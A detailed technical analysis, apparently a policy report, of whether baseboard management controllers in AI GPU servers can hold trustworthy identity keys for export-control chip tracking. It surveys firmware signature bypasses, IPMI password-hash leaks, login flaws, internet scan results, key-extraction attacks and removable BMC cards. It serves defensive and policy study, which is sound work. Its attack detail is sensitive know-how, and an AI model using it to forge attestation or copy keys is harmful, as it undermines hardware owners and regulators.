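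Anyone who obtained the test key's private half could sign altered firmware that passes those checks. Binarly thinks Supermicro generated its production key inside dedicated security hardware, but probably not the test key. The test key's certificate is valid for almost 50 years, compared with 15 for the production key's. Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* (2024) rates the problem's severity 9.1 out of 10.

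Supermicro replied that its products were not affected. It said that the BMC must verify the whole file with the production key before it can use the test key on any part, and that the company strictly controls access to the test key's private half. Binarly accepted that the private key had not leaked and that nobody could exploit the problem at the time. But it could not inspect the BMC's permanent start-up code, and said it had no evidence that this code checks the whole file.

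CVE-2025-6198 weakened the first half of Supermicro's reply. Matrosov, Binarly's chief executive, told The Hacker News (2025) that the company's statement was inaccurate because the flaw bypassed the root of trust. His conclusion is fair for the X13SEM-F's whole-file check, which Binarly had defeated. Exploiting the test key would still have required its private half. The January 2026 patches restore the whole-file check for updates, but they offer little protection against somebody who has the private key and writes directly to flash.

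Matrosov recommended separate signing keys for each product line, so that one leak would not expose every Supermicro server. In a tracking scheme, a key leaked in 2035 could undermine servers sold in 2025 if their chips permanently trust it.

### The administrator requirement

According to Binarly, an attacker needs administrator rights on either the host or the BMC's web page to exploit CVE-2024-10237. CVE-2025-6198 has similar requirements, and the later bypasses use the same update process. Binarly notes in its advisory on CVE-2025-12007 that an outsider without those rights could instead trick an administrator into installing an altered file.

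That requirement lowers the official severity scores. At disclosure, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198 scored 6.6 and 6.4 (medium), but Supermicro now rates both at 7.2 (high). Tenable's *CVE-2024-10237* (2025) also gives the original flaw a 7.2, and Supermicro gives the same score to the two flaws patched in January 2026.

In the standard scoring formula, the factor for required privileges is 0.27 if the attacker needs high privileges and 0.85 if the attacker needs none. Changing only that factor raises the score from 7.2 to 9.8, the score HPE gave the iLO 4 login bypass. CISA assessed CVE-2025-12007 differently from Supermicro. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of flaws, lists CISA's score of 8.4, which assumes that the attacker has access to the machine but needs no special rights.

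The requirement for administrator rights protects an honest owner, because an intruder has to obtain them before the signature check matters. A company under inspection already has those rights, so the requirement does not protect a regulator, for whom 9.8 is the more realistic score.

Without a working signature check, an owner could install firmware that gives false reports, as iLOBleed did, and that can use any identity key the genuine BMC firmware can use. This would not affect the GPUs' on-die keys.

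Supermicro says in its bulletins on all five flaws that it knows of no malicious use. According to MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), CISA's notes in the catalogue also list no exploitation of CVE-2025-6198 as of September 2025 or of CVE-2025-12007 as of January 2026. This is decent evidence that intruders were not using the flaws widely, but much weaker evidence that owners were not, because a company that altered its own servers would have no victim to complain and no reason to report itself.

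### Boards for HGX systems

Supermicro's bulletins list motherboards rather than complete servers, so identifying the AI servers requires matching the boards to product pages. Supermicro sells an eight-GPU HGX B300 server on the X14DBG-LC board. Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer AS -8126GS-NB3RT* (2026) describes another eight-GPU HGX B300 server, with AMD processors, on the H14DSG-OM. An HGX B200 system uses the H14DSG-OD, according to Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer AS -A126GS-TNBR* (2025).

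Supermicro lists all three boards as needing fixes for CVE-2025-6198 and CVE-2025-12007. Binarly demonstrated the flaws on other boards, so the evidence for these three is Supermicro's listing. The product page for the X14DBG-LC server advertises signed firmware, a silicon root of trust and remote attestation.

None of the bulletins lists the X14DBG-DAP, which Supermicro's *Overview* names as the motherboard of another HGX B200 server. Its firmware may have had a sound signature check from the start, but the board's absence from the bulletins is weak evidence of that.

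In June 2026, Supermicro announced another flaw in the same three boards. The security team at CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, found that the BMC did not properly filter special characters in its email settings. An administrator could use this to make the BMC run commands, which could permanently compromise the controller. Supermicro also scored this flaw 7.2 and knew of no malicious use.

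| Firmware version with the fix on all three HGX boards | Flaw it fixed | Bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| 01.03.00.01 | CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 |
| 01.04.00.07 | CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 |
| 01.07.00.11 | Commands through the email settings | June 2026 |

A tracking scheme that required fully patched firmware would have had to raise its minimum version three times in nine months. Honest owners would have needed time to comply with each increase, particularly for the January 2026 fix, because Supermicro says some boards need a transitional version first.

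The email flaw may also bring back the signature problem on servers that aren't updated past the January version. If the HGX boards run their newest signature check in the BMC's ordinary operating system, as the X13SEM-F does, an administrator might be able to use the email flaw to take control of that system and skip the check. This is an inference, because CoreWeave and Binarly reported their findings separately.

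## OpenBMC and IPMI: login flaws and the 2026 scans

OpenBMC is a version of Linux for BMCs, hosted by the Linux Foundation. Its source code is public, whereas researchers had to study iLO, MegaRAC and Supermicro's firmware without the source code. Any company can change OpenBMC and build it into a product. Moore names Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and the Chinese server maker H3C among its users, along with hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), and expects its use to grow. IBM uses it in its Power servers.

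TechSpot reports that some of the 2026 login flaws affect NVIDIA and H3C systems derived from OpenBMC, but it doesn't name the server models. Moore's test results include NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own BMC. The newer DGX servers may well run OpenBMC too, but neither source names a DGX model.

### The host's way into BMC memory

Many server makers buy their BMC chips from ASPEED, a Taiwanese company. In January 2019, three researchers published a flaw in its AST2400 and AST2500 chips, CVE-2019-6260, which they nicknamed Pantsdown. The chips have four built-in links through which the host can read and write the BMC's memory. The links require no BMC account and are on unless the firmware switches them off.

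A program with full rights on the host could therefore reach any address in the BMC, including the memory that held the BMC's running copy of Linux and the controller for its flash chip. This involves no login and no traffic on the management network, so the usual logs would not show it.

Whether a server has the problem depends on its firmware settings. Moore says manufacturers kept shipping affected parts for years after 2019. In the DEF CON slides, Moore adds the newer AST2600 to the chips that ship with the links on, and warns that an attacker can later clear some of the BMC's protective settings.

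This is one of the more serious flaws for chip tracking. If the links are on, an owner who runs the host can read any identity key that the BMC's firmware loads into memory, however good the firmware's login and signature checks are. The links do not expose a key held in an eRoT, because that key never enters the BMC's memory.

OpenBMC also treats every command from the host as if it came from an administrator. Its filter can restrict the host to a list of approved commands, but the operator has to turn it on. Some companies that rent out whole servers disable the host's command channel altogether.

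### Why IPMI gives out a password hash

IPMI's current login procedure dates from 2004. It has four steps:

1. The client and the BMC agree on which algorithms to use.
2. The client sends a username and a nonce.
3. The BMC replies with its own nonce and a hash that it calculates from that user's password.
4. The client sends back a hash of its own. If it is correct, the BMC opens a session.

The BMC's hash in step 3 proves that the BMC knows the password, so an administrator can tell it from an impostor. In simplified form, the calculation is

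hash = HMAC(password, session numbers ‖ nonces ‖ username)

HMAC is a standard function that combines a secret with a message. The client already has everything in the formula except the password. A stranger can therefore stop after step 3, calculate the hash for one guessed password after another, and see which one matches. The BMC never receives the guesses, so it counts no failed logins and doesn't lock the account.

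This is CVE-2013-4786, the IPMI weakness that NVIDIA's team used in its study of MegaRAC. The IPMI standard requires the hash in step 3, so a manufacturer cannot remove the weakness and still follow the standard. The owner can turn IPMI off and use Redfish, or choose a long password. An unusual username also helps, since some BMCs reject requests for usernames that do not exist.

An eRoT also responds to anyone who sends it a nonce, but this is safe because its private key is a random number hundreds of bits long, which nobody can guess. Passwords are easier to guess because people and factories pick them from much smaller sets.

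The standard also affects how BMCs store passwords. Most computers keep only a one-way hash of each password, but a BMC needs the password itself for step 3, so it must store it in a recoverable form. If the BMC encrypts the password, it also needs the decryption key. Moore found that OpenBMC derives this key from a file kept beside the encrypted passwords, while Supermicro uses one key for its whole product range. Better storage is possible when the maker pays for it, as Lenovo does by keeping a separate key for each board in a security chip.

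Passwords also remain in a server's flash memory when it is sold. In 2013 the US government advised owners to wipe them at the end of a machine's life. If the manufacturer offered no way to do this, CISA's *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)* (2013) recommended destroying the flash chip or the motherboard.

### Logins that skip the password

The hash only helps someone who can guess the password. A more serious group of flaws makes the password unnecessary.

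In 2021, Google's security researchers reported a login flaw in OpenBMC, CVE-2021-39296, which has the maximum severity score of 10. According to Vulners' *CVE-2021-39296*, an attacker could send specially made IPMI messages to OpenBMC 2.9, bypass the login and take full control. Moore groups it with flaws that let the sender of a message choose which checks the BMC carries out.

Moore describes it as the only flaw in the IPMI protocol layer published between 2013 and 2026. Moore seems to have overlooked CERT/CC's *BMC software fails to validate IPMI session* (2024), which warned that BMCs from several manufacturers did not protect the integrity of IPMI sessions. An attacker on the management network could take over another user's session and run commands in it.

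In August 2026, Moore presented a much larger set of login flaws. Some BMCs accepted login steps out of order. Each step depends on the one before, since the BMC cannot check a password until it knows which user is logging in. The affected firmware did not confirm that the earlier step had happened, so it could compare the client's answer with a leftover or default value instead of a real password, and open a session if they matched. In other cases, the BMC did not confirm that the method agreed in step 1 included a password.

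Other BMCs let the sender choose whether messages were checked after login. The two sides agree at the start to sign and encrypt their messages, but the affected firmware used a label in each incoming message to determine whether it was signed. If the label marked the message as unsigned, the BMC skipped the signature check and ran the command. Moore found this mistake in three separately written families of firmware. TechSpot lists HPE, Supermicro and older Intel systems as affected. Some BMCs also number their sessions with a simple counter, so an attacker can guess the number of someone else's open session.

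Most of the flaws Moore found require a valid login. The exceptions are four attack routes, on three makers' firmware, that give an attacker administrator rights without a password. Moore found it harder to alter the firmware with those rights, and harder still to reach the host.

### OpenBMC's flaws and their fixes

In his DEF CON slides, Moore attributes two of the new login flaws to OpenBMC. In one, the BMC lets a client attach a different user to an open session. In the other, the BMC keeps using a default key when it should use one based on the user's password.

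In his Black Hat slides, Moore lists a session flaw as CVE-2026-16140 and CVE-2026-16141 without naming the product. The descriptions match the OpenBMC session flaw, so these are very probably its CVE numbers. The description of CVE-2026-65219 is similar to OpenBMC's default-key flaw, but it would fit a Supermicro flaw equally well.

| Flaw | What the BMC failed to check | What is known about a fix |
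|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-39296 | That the client had completed the login | Five changes to OpenBMC's source code, all still in place |
| Probably CVE-2026-16140 and CVE-2026-16141 | That an open session still belonged to the user who started it | Disclosed in September 2026 |
| Default key, number uncertain | That the key came from the user's password | Disclosed in September 2026 |
| CVE-2026-7868, in IBM's version | That a read-only user had the right to change privileges | IBM firmware FW1110.30 for Power11 servers |

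Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind* (2026) described Moore's findings as largely unpatched on 10 August. Moore's company, runZero, published the OpenBMC login and privilege flaws on 15 September and rated them critical. Publication does not prove that a fix existed by then, because runZero had said it would release details as its disclosure deadlines expired. Even a fix in the shared source code would protect a server only after its maker had built the fix into a firmware release and the owner had installed that release.

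IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868* covers a flaw that let users with read-only accounts make themselves administrators. It affected versions up to FW1060.71 in the older of two firmware series. A different flaw, in the update process, followed in August 2026. Lutra Security's *IBM OpenBMC Code Execution* (2026) lists it as affecting versions up to FW1060.80, so an owner who had updated to fix the first flaw could still have the second.

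The update flaw lets an administrator run unapproved code on the BMC under certain conditions. Its severity score is only 6.8, but it is more useful to a tracked server's owner than the login bypasses are.

### runZero's scan

Moore collected 282 firmware versions from 40 makers, unpacked them, and spent a month searching them for flaws with heavy use of AI models. The search produced 123 confirmed findings in products from 31 makers, of which Moore rated nine critical and 14 high. By August, runZero had drafted 35 advisories for eight of those makers. Moore needed a scan to count machines rather than flaws.

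For the public part of the scan, Moore gathered 170,869 internet addresses by searching for 79 types of management device. Moore's scanner tried 63 network ports at each address, and 126,151 hosts answered. A second sample came from the internal networks of runZero's customers.

Moore's comparison of the two samples uses a slightly smaller public total of 125,430 devices, 82,455 of them BMCs. All the figures below use that total.

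| Measure | Public internet | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Open without a credential, through flaws known before | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Open without a credential, with the new flaws counted | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Gave out a password hash | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

The elevenfold rise on the public internet comes from new knowledge about the same machines, which were just as open before Moore looked. The size of the rise depends on the definition of "open". In the DEF CON slides, Moore also counts default and weak passwords, and the rise is from 8% to 21%.

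The public percentages are probably too low, because about 22% of the hosts that answered were decoys, which security researchers put online to attract attackers. Moore's scanner recognised them and did not test them, but Moore left them in the total. Without them, the share open to anyone is about

22.9% / (1 − 0.22) ≈ 29%

This is almost the same as the share in company networks, which contained no decoys. A firewall around the management network keeps outsiders from reaching these BMCs, but the BMCs themselves are no more secure than BMCs without one.

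The company sample has its own bias, since runZero's customers pay for help finding exposed devices. They may be more careful than average or have more old equipment. Moore's totals also do not separate AI servers from the rest, but Kerner reports that some of the affected machines carried a million dollars' worth of GPUs behind a web login with no password.

### Lava's scan

Lava, a data-centre security company, ran a narrower scan on 6 May 2026, looking only for IPMI on the public internet. Using the search engine Shodan, it found 36,872 addresses that answered, and 24,650 of them (67%) gave out at least one password hash before login, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026).

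That is within 6% of Moore's 23,288, which makes both counts more believable. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the surveys were independent, but Moore also drew on Shodan.

Lava then tested the hashes against lists of common passwords. It found a match for a named account, such as an administrator's, at 2,340 addresses. At another 6,240, the BMC returned a hash for an empty username that had a weak password. Lava judged that an attacker could recover the passwords for about a third of all the hashes from public lists or factory password patterns.

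Factory password patterns matter most for new servers. Supermicro used to ship every BMC with the same password. It now prints a different one on each machine, always ten capital letters, so there are 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) possibilities. Lava estimates that eight GPUs could try them all in about an hour.

Lava checked this on two current Supermicro systems at a US company that rents out GPU servers and allows outsiders to test its internet-facing machines. It recovered both passwords, which had the factory format. The researchers did not log in. They reported the problem the same day, and the company closed the access. Two machines at one company are weak evidence of how common this is, and a machine at a GPU provider does not necessarily contain GPUs.

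In its laboratory, Lava also timed a search of HPE's eight-character factory passwords. Eight graphics cards needed 32 seconds per hash. At that speed, one machine could finish the search Moore left incomplete in five or six days, covering all 14,579 iLO hashes.

Supermicro told Lava that the attack was plausible, repeated its advice to change the factory password, and promised to consider longer factory passwords. Longer passwords would solve the problem because each additional letter multiplies the search time by 26. The search that takes one hour for ten letters would take about 35,000 years for 16.

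BTW Media cautions against reading the scan as a count of break-ins. When an address returns a hash, the password may not be recoverable from it, and a recovered password does not show that anyone used it. More than half of the BMCs that answered were Supermicro's, but nobody can conclude that Supermicro's are worse without knowing how many BMCs each company has sold. Lava did find one iLO 4 whose login page displayed a ransom demand, so somebody had got into that controller.

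A recovered IPMI password can also work on the BMC's Redfish and web interfaces, because the three frequently share accounts (Plumb, 2026, *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*). Lava's researchers, quoted by Techzine, say the same login often works on other management systems in the data centre. In a tracking scheme, an intruder with Redfish access could request signatures from an eRoT, just as the owner can.

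Both Lava and runZero advise operators to keep BMCs off the public internet, and a location check has to work within that advice. If landmark servers had to connect to each BMC directly, owners would have to open thousands of BMCs to outside traffic, and some would reasonably refuse. The BMC could instead open the connection itself, as iLO does with HPE's cloud service, so the firewall could keep blocking all incoming connections. The check could also go through a company's VPN, but the extra delay would make the location estimate less precise.

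### Does open source help?

A regulator has some reason to prefer a BMC whose code is public. Its own experts could read the code that handles an identity key instead of relying on the manufacturer's description. If the manufacturer also published the exact version and build instructions, the regulator could build the firmware itself and work out the fingerprint that an eRoT should report. Google's 2021 report led to fixes that anyone can inspect, whereas Binarly had to reverse-engineer each new Supermicro release to discover that the patch had failed.

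OpenBMC's code is public, but five years after Google's report, Moore found more flaws in how it handles IPMI logins. Closed firmware had the same kinds of flaw, so the comparison doesn't favour closed code either. The IPMI standard is complicated, and several teams independently made similar mistakes with it.

One mistake in OpenBMC can reach NVIDIA, Dell, Supermicro, H3C and the hyperscalers, and attackers can use a public fix to find the flaw before all of those companies have released their updates. A flaw in AMI's closed firmware can spread across manufacturers just as widely, so the risk comes more from the code's popularity than from its openness.

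Keeping code secret also protects it less than it used to. Moore extracted a complete file system from the firmware of 33 of the 40 makers, using ordinary tools and no secret keys. Moore was also tracking 12 weaknesses in one part of iLO 4's closed firmware, and gave that part to eight AI models as a test. All eight models found six of the weaknesses, though two others turned up in only one model's results.

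OpenBMC's openness does make it easier for a dishonest owner to have a server report a false inventory, because the owner can start from readable source code without the months of reverse engineering that iLO required. The altered firmware still has to pass the manufacturer's signature check.

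## Can a BMC-held key be copied?

Whether a BMC-held key can be copied depends on where the server's maker put it, and on whether the BMC's firmware ever receives the key itself or only signatures made with it. A maker has roughly four choices, one of which is fuses, a small memory inside a chip that a factory can write once and nobody can erase.

| What identifies the server | What control of the BMC's firmware gives an attacker | What physical access adds |
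|---|---|---|
| A readable identifier, with no key | The ability to report any identifier | Very little |
| A key file in flash | The key | The key, without a login or a firmware flaw |
| A secret fused into the BMC chip | The secret, if running firmware can read the fuses. Otherwise, at most the keys that start-up code derives from it | Laboratory attacks on one chip at a time, and a way around weak start-up checks |
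| A key in a separate security chip | Signatures, but normally not the key | Laboratory attacks on that chip, and access to the wires between it and the BMC |

### An identifier with no key

IPMI already includes an identifier called the System GUID. It is a 16-byte number that a BMC sends to anyone who requests it, without requiring a login. In Moore's scan, 33,440 machines on the public internet returned one. Dell's GUID contains the server's service tag (Dell's serial number). HPE's contains a part number, a factory code and a serial number, and Supermicro's contains a board code and the address of a built-in network port.

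A GUID, like a serial number, is easy to copy, so a verifier could use it to look up a server's record but not to confirm that the right server had answered. Some BMCs return a GUID of all zeros, which doesn't identify a record.

### A key file in flash

Passwords are the best-documented secrets in BMC firmware. The IPMI login requires BMCs to store passwords in a recoverable form, so the decryption key must also be stored somewhere. Moore compared three kinds of firmware.

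| Firmware | Where the decryption key is | What one key opens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBMC | Derived from a file beside the encrypted passwords | Every account on one machine |
| Supermicro | Inside the firmware, identical on every machine | Any password database exported from the installed base |
| Lenovo XCC | In a secure element (a small security chip) on the board | The accounts on one board |

Supermicro publishes that firmware, so its key is effectively public.

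OpenBMC may be weaker than the table suggests. In *ipmi password storage* (April 2020), the OpenBMC developer Mauery wrote that the default key file was the same on every BMC built with the default settings. Anyone who had the encrypted passwords from one of those machines could decrypt them without reading its key file. Mauery called the scheme obfuscation because OpenBMC had no secure way to store keys.

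Mauery proposed deriving a longer key from each machine's ID number. Another developer, Alexander Tereschenko, objected that the ID number was also stored in a file on the BMC, so an attacker who could copy the passwords could probably copy it too. Mauery agreed that anyone who can read one file can probably read them all. Six years later, Moore found that the key material was still stored beside the passwords.

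If a maker kept an identity key in an ordinary file, altered firmware could read it. An owner could also copy the key without altering the firmware, by opening the case and reading the whole flash chip with a hardware programmer. Even a fully patched BMC would not prevent this. Encrypting the file would help only if the decryption key were stored somewhere other than the flash chip.

### What password storage shows about identity keys

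Mauery's main difficulty with password storage was that the AST2500, a common ASPEED BMC chip, offered no secure storage. Storing an identity key in the same chip would present the same problem unless the maker added a security chip.

Storing plaintext passwords is weaker evidence about how a maker treats identity keys, because IPMI requires the BMC to handle the password. An identity key only has to produce signatures, which a security chip can do without releasing the key. OSFC's *IPMI HTTPS Interface*, a conference talk on OpenBMC, describes a replacement login that removes the need to store plaintext passwords.

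In Dell's iDRAC10, Moore found a fallback settings-encryption key that developers had marked for removal before release. The older iDRAC9, however, keeps its identity key in the hardware-backed store that NCC Group reviewed. Judging Dell's identity keys by the fallback key would therefore probably be too pessimistic.

In Lenovo's design, a secure element protects the key that unlocks the passwords, but the BMC still needs the passwords in usable form. Code that controls a Lenovo BMC can therefore presumably get that machine's passwords, although it gets nothing from other machines.

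A maker could keep an identity key encrypted in flash and decrypt it into the BMC's memory for each signature. The maker could truthfully list a secure element on the specification sheet, but altered firmware could still copy the key from memory. A regulator would need to know whether the signing happens inside the secure element.

### A secret fused into the BMC chip

ASPEED's newer AST2600 has memory that a maker can write only once. According to *docs/system/arm/aspeed*, documentation for an emulator of these chips, this memory holds settings, keys and the maker's own data. The key is normally public. *Create AST2600 OTP image*, a message to OpenBMC's developers, describes storing in the chip the public key used to check the bootloader's signature. An attacker gains nothing by copying a public key, so a server can have a root of trust in its AST2600 without having a secret identity there.

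No published server design appears to fuse a private identity key into an AST2600. If ordinary BMC firmware could read the fuses in such a design, an altered version could copy the key as easily as a file. Compromising that firmware would not expose the key if the hardware blocked access to the fuses before the firmware started.

A developer who signs as Vernon warned in *Secure boot/signed images and GPL code* that if a maker leaves some of the AST2600's slots for fused public keys empty, somebody can add a new key, retire the old ones and take control of the system. Filling every slot prevents this, but it also prevents a legitimate buyer from switching to their own firmware. An export-control scheme would presumably accept that restriction.

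An alternative is to let owners change the key and make the change visible. *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC* describes an OpenBMC design that records in a TPM which key approved the firmware, so that attestation can reveal it. A verifier could then reject any server whose firmware the owner had signed.

Dell's iDRAC9 is a BMC that ties its secrets to its own chip. Permanent start-up code checks the firmware and refuses older versions. Since version 3.21.21.21, most programs on the controller have had restricted rights, so a flaw in the web server, for instance, need not expose the key store. NCC Group judged encrypted storage and start-up checks together effective against direct attacks on the store. But its review considered an attacker who has the server briefly in transit, whereas an owner has years and can practise on spare machines.

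HPE's iLO 7 has an enclave on the BMC chip. According to Tech Field Day, the enclave supports backing up keys to external security hardware. Backups make sense for the keys that encrypt a customer's disks, but a backup of an identity key would be a copy, so HPE would have to exclude that key.

### Keys that depend on the firmware

DICE, the scheme that NVIDIA's eRoTs follow, gives a device a different key if somebody changes its firmware. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out the process:

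1. When the device resets, its start-up code reads a unique device secret (UDS), which is typically in fuses.
2. The start-up code takes a fingerprint of the first firmware that it will run.
3. It combines the two into a new secret, the compound device identifier (CDI).
4. The hardware blocks access to the UDS until the next reset.
5. The start-up code passes the CDI to the firmware and starts it.

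The specification allows this formula for step 3:

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(first firmware))

H produces the fingerprint, and HMAC is the same one-way function that IPMI uses for its password replies. The firmware then derives its signing keys from the CDI.

This would help on a BMC with a faulty signature check, like those on Supermicro's boards. Altered firmware would still start but would not receive the genuine firmware's key. However, the formula covers only the first firmware, so each stage has to add a fingerprint of the next. If the chain stopped at the bootloader, an altered operating system would get the genuine key.

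NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain with two such stages, like the ConnectX-8's. The network card generates both certificates each time it starts and keeps them in internal memory that loses its contents without power. Customers can add their own certificate chains in other slots, so a verifier should accept only the chain that leads to NVIDIA.

If DICE runs on an eRoT, the key presumably derives from the eRoT's own firmware, so altering the BMC's firmware would leave the key unchanged. The alteration would appear only in the fingerprints that the eRoT signs, and a verifier who checked the signature but ignored the fingerprints would miss it.

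Two features of DICE matter more when the owner is the suspect. Under the DICE specification, the manufacturer or the owner may know the UDS, depending on how the factory sets it. An owner who knew the UDS could calculate every key on a laptop, so a tracking scheme would have to rule out the owner knowing it. The calculation is also repeatable, so if the owner reinstalls an old firmware version, the device derives its old key again. Any certificate for that key still works unless the verifier has withdrawn it.

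### When the compromise happens after start-up

DICE hashes firmware before it runs, so an attacker who takes over genuine firmware while it is running may find the device's key already in memory. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a device may be open to impersonation if it leaks its Compound Device Identifier (CDI), the secret from which DICE keys are derived.

In *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation*, Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber (2022) demonstrated key copying on a small Bluetooth microcontroller. They deliberately added a memory flaw to its firmware and exploited it over the network to take control of the running device. Their malware saved the valid signing key in flash. After a restart, DICE derived a new key because the firmware had changed, but the malware replaced it with the saved one. The device then signed a fresh nonce correctly, and the verifier accepted it. The code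 that saved and restored the key took up less than 300 bytes.

The researchers kept the key on the same device because they wanted to hide malware. An owner who wanted to evade tracking could copy the key to another machine. The experiment does not apply directly to BMCs, because the researchers excluded devices that run Linux. Linux can stop one program from reading another's memory, but an attacker with full rights on the BMC can usually bypass that protection, unless the key is in separate hardware.

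Hristozov and colleagues suggest several defences, and some suit chip tracking better than others. A firmware update produces a new key, so a device that can sign only with the old one is suspect. But if the update doesn't fix the flaw, the attacker can steal the new key in the same way.

Another defence is to sign once, immediately after start-up, and erase the key before the device accepts any network traffic. This does not work for a delay-based location check, because the device would have to sign before it could receive the verifier's nonce.

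Mixing a fresh nonce into the key at each restart is more promising. The verifier sends the nonce, the BMC restarts, and the start-up code derives a new key, which makes any saved key useless. A restart would be awkward for a car's control unit, but a BMC can normally restart while the host keeps working. An owner who can reliably exploit a flaw in the genuine firmware could still start it, break into it and copy the new key, but that copy would work only until the verifier demanded another restart.

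### Using a key without copying it

If the key is in a separate security chip, such as an eRoT, an attacker who controls the BMC can request signatures but cannot read the key. Supermicro suggests that management software use another such chip, the server's TPM, to authenticate the server.

Location checks are much easier to cheat with copied keys than with keys that remain inside their chips. Suppose an owner secretly moves 1,000 servers from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. If the owner has copied their keys, one laptop in Kuala Lumpur can answer for all of them within a millisecond or so. If the keys are still inside the chips in Shenzhen, each answer takes at least 25 ms, and the owner has to keep all 1,000 chips powered and connected. An owner who uses malicious code to get signatures from a chip can no longer do so once somebody removes the code, while a copied key works until the verifier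 withdraws its certificate.

The chip's rules about what it signs matter almost as much. An eRoT signs fingerprints it took itself, but some chips may sign any data the BMC submits. Altered BMC firmware could use such a chip to sign a false list of GPUs.

It could also have the chip sign a certificate for a second key that the owner generated on a laptop. If the verifier accepted that certificate, the laptop could impersonate the server from then on, giving the owner nearly everything that copying the key would. A verifier can prevent this by rejecting any certificate signed by a device key, except those the DICE design requires.

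An owner with physical access could also install a device like TPM Genie, which sits on the wires between a security chip and the rest of the computer and can alter the messages. NCC Group considered such devices in its review of Dell's system. They do not obtain the private key, but they could change what the chip receives, so even a valid signature might cover false input.

### Has anyone stolen a key from such a chip?

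There appears to be no published case of anyone stealing an identity key from a BMC's separate security chip. The closest published case concerns the LPC55S69, an NXP microcontroller that the server company Oxide chose as the root of trust for its machines. Abbott (2022) reported in *Another vulnerability in the LPC55S69 ROM* that an attacker could extract the chip's DICE device secret and derive its keys elsewhere.

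The flaw was in the code for installing signed updates. The chip copied part of an update into memory before checking the signature, and did not limit how much it copied. A malformed update could therefore take control of the chip without a valid signature. The device secret was still readable because the update code runs before the hardware closes access to it.

The faulty code was in permanent memory, so no firmware update could repair it. Oxide could avoid the flaw only by blocking all access to that code, and NXP confirmed that a full fix required a new version of the chip. NXP's *MCU ROM SB2 loader Vulnerability* (2022) lists the flaw as affecting some processors.

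Oxide had found another flaw in the same chip a year earlier while assessing it for this role (Oxide, 2021). *A Gap in the TrustZone Preset Settings for the LPC55S69* (Abbott, 2023) describes more ways to expose the device secret, though these require a signed firmware image or access during manufacturing. Oxide kept using the chip despite these flaws.

Nobody reported a theft from a customer's server in any of these cases, but they show that an ordinary programming mistake can leak a dedicated security chip's most important secret. Such a mistake can also make copying keys much faster. A laboratory that needed a week to extract each key would take about 190 years to extract 10,000, while an attack through software could take minutes per server.

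Published flaws in NVIDIA's management hardware mostly concern the controllers. Besides the HMC flaw in the GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* describes one in the HMC on Hopper boards. The lack of reports about eRoTs is only mildly reassuring, because it could mean that they are harder to break or that fewer people have examined them.

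Attackers have also had little reason to try. Someone who wants to wipe disks or steal data gains nothing from a server's identity key, and no export-control scheme yet depends on one. A tracking scheme would give owners a reason to copy keys, and an owner who succeeded would have a strong reason to hide it. Tests in which independent laboratories tried to extract keys from several eRoTs and published the results would be much better evidence than the current lack of public reports.

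## Can a BMC-held identity be separated from the GPUs?

Even if nobody can extract a key from its chip, the key moves with the chip. In many servers that chip is on a different board from the GPUs, and in some it is on a removable card. An owner who cannot copy the key may therefore still be able to leave the chip where the server is supposed to be and move the GPUs elsewhere.

### The BMC on a plug-in card

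The Open Compute Project's standard for BMC cards is the Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module (DC-SCM). It defines the electrical and mechanical design of a card that takes over a server's management, security and control functions (Antmicro, 2025). The processors and memory stay on a separate board, the host processor module.

Cloudflare's *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023) gives cost as one reason for putting the BMC on a separate card. Fast memory and processors need a circuit board with 14 or more layers of expensive material, while a BMC needs only eight or ten layers of cheaper material. A company can also upgrade the card without redesigning the rest of the server, or reuse an old card in a new server generation.

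Cloudflare's card, which it designed with Lenovo, has an ASPEED AST2600 as the BMC and a second ASPEED chip that checks firmware. Flex sells cards with the same two chips, a TPM, and the flash memory for both the BMC and the BIOS. If an owner moves a card like this to another server, the security chip, the BMC and the BMC's firmware move with it, so the fingerprint of the BMC's firmware can stay the same.

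Moving the card to another server should also be easy, by design. Cloudflare uses one OpenBMC image for several server models, and the firmware detects the model and loads the right settings. The standard leaves some choices to each maker, so not every card works in every server, but an owner with a thousand identical servers can fit a card from one into any of the others.

The clearest example among AI servers is Catalina, Meta's version of the GB200 NVL72 rack system. NVIDIA's reference design puts the BMC on its own management board. Meta replaces that board with a DC-SCM, according to *Meta’s Catalina Platform (NVL72)* (Arnold and Bowman, 2025). The card also carries two TPMs, one for the BMC and one for the host, so someone who removes it also takes the host's TPM.

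Other rack systems have a separate BMC part that may or may not follow the standard. NVIDIA lists a "BMC module" in the compute tray of its DGX GB200, and Lenovo Press lists a BMC card in the tray of a GB300 NVL72. Lenovo treats the DC-SCM as an ordinary spare part on at least some servers, and its *Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) replacement* covers removal and installation.

These systems also have fewer GPUs per BMC. A DGX GB200 tray has four. Catalina spreads 72 GPUs over 36 trays, so each card's identity would cover only two. An operator with 100,000 GPUs would have to register 25,000 controllers with DGX GB200 trays or 50,000 with Catalina, compared with 12,500 with eight-GPU servers.

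### Removable GPU boards and replacement motherboards

The GPUs in an eight-GPU server can be removed as a unit on their HGX baseboard. The Open Compute Project's *HGX Form Factor R1 Specification* (2022) covers the baseboard's physical design, cooling, power supply, PCIe connections and management, so server makers can design a chassis around it. An owner can remove the baseboard without damaging the host BMC, and a buyer abroad would need a compatible chassis but not the original one.

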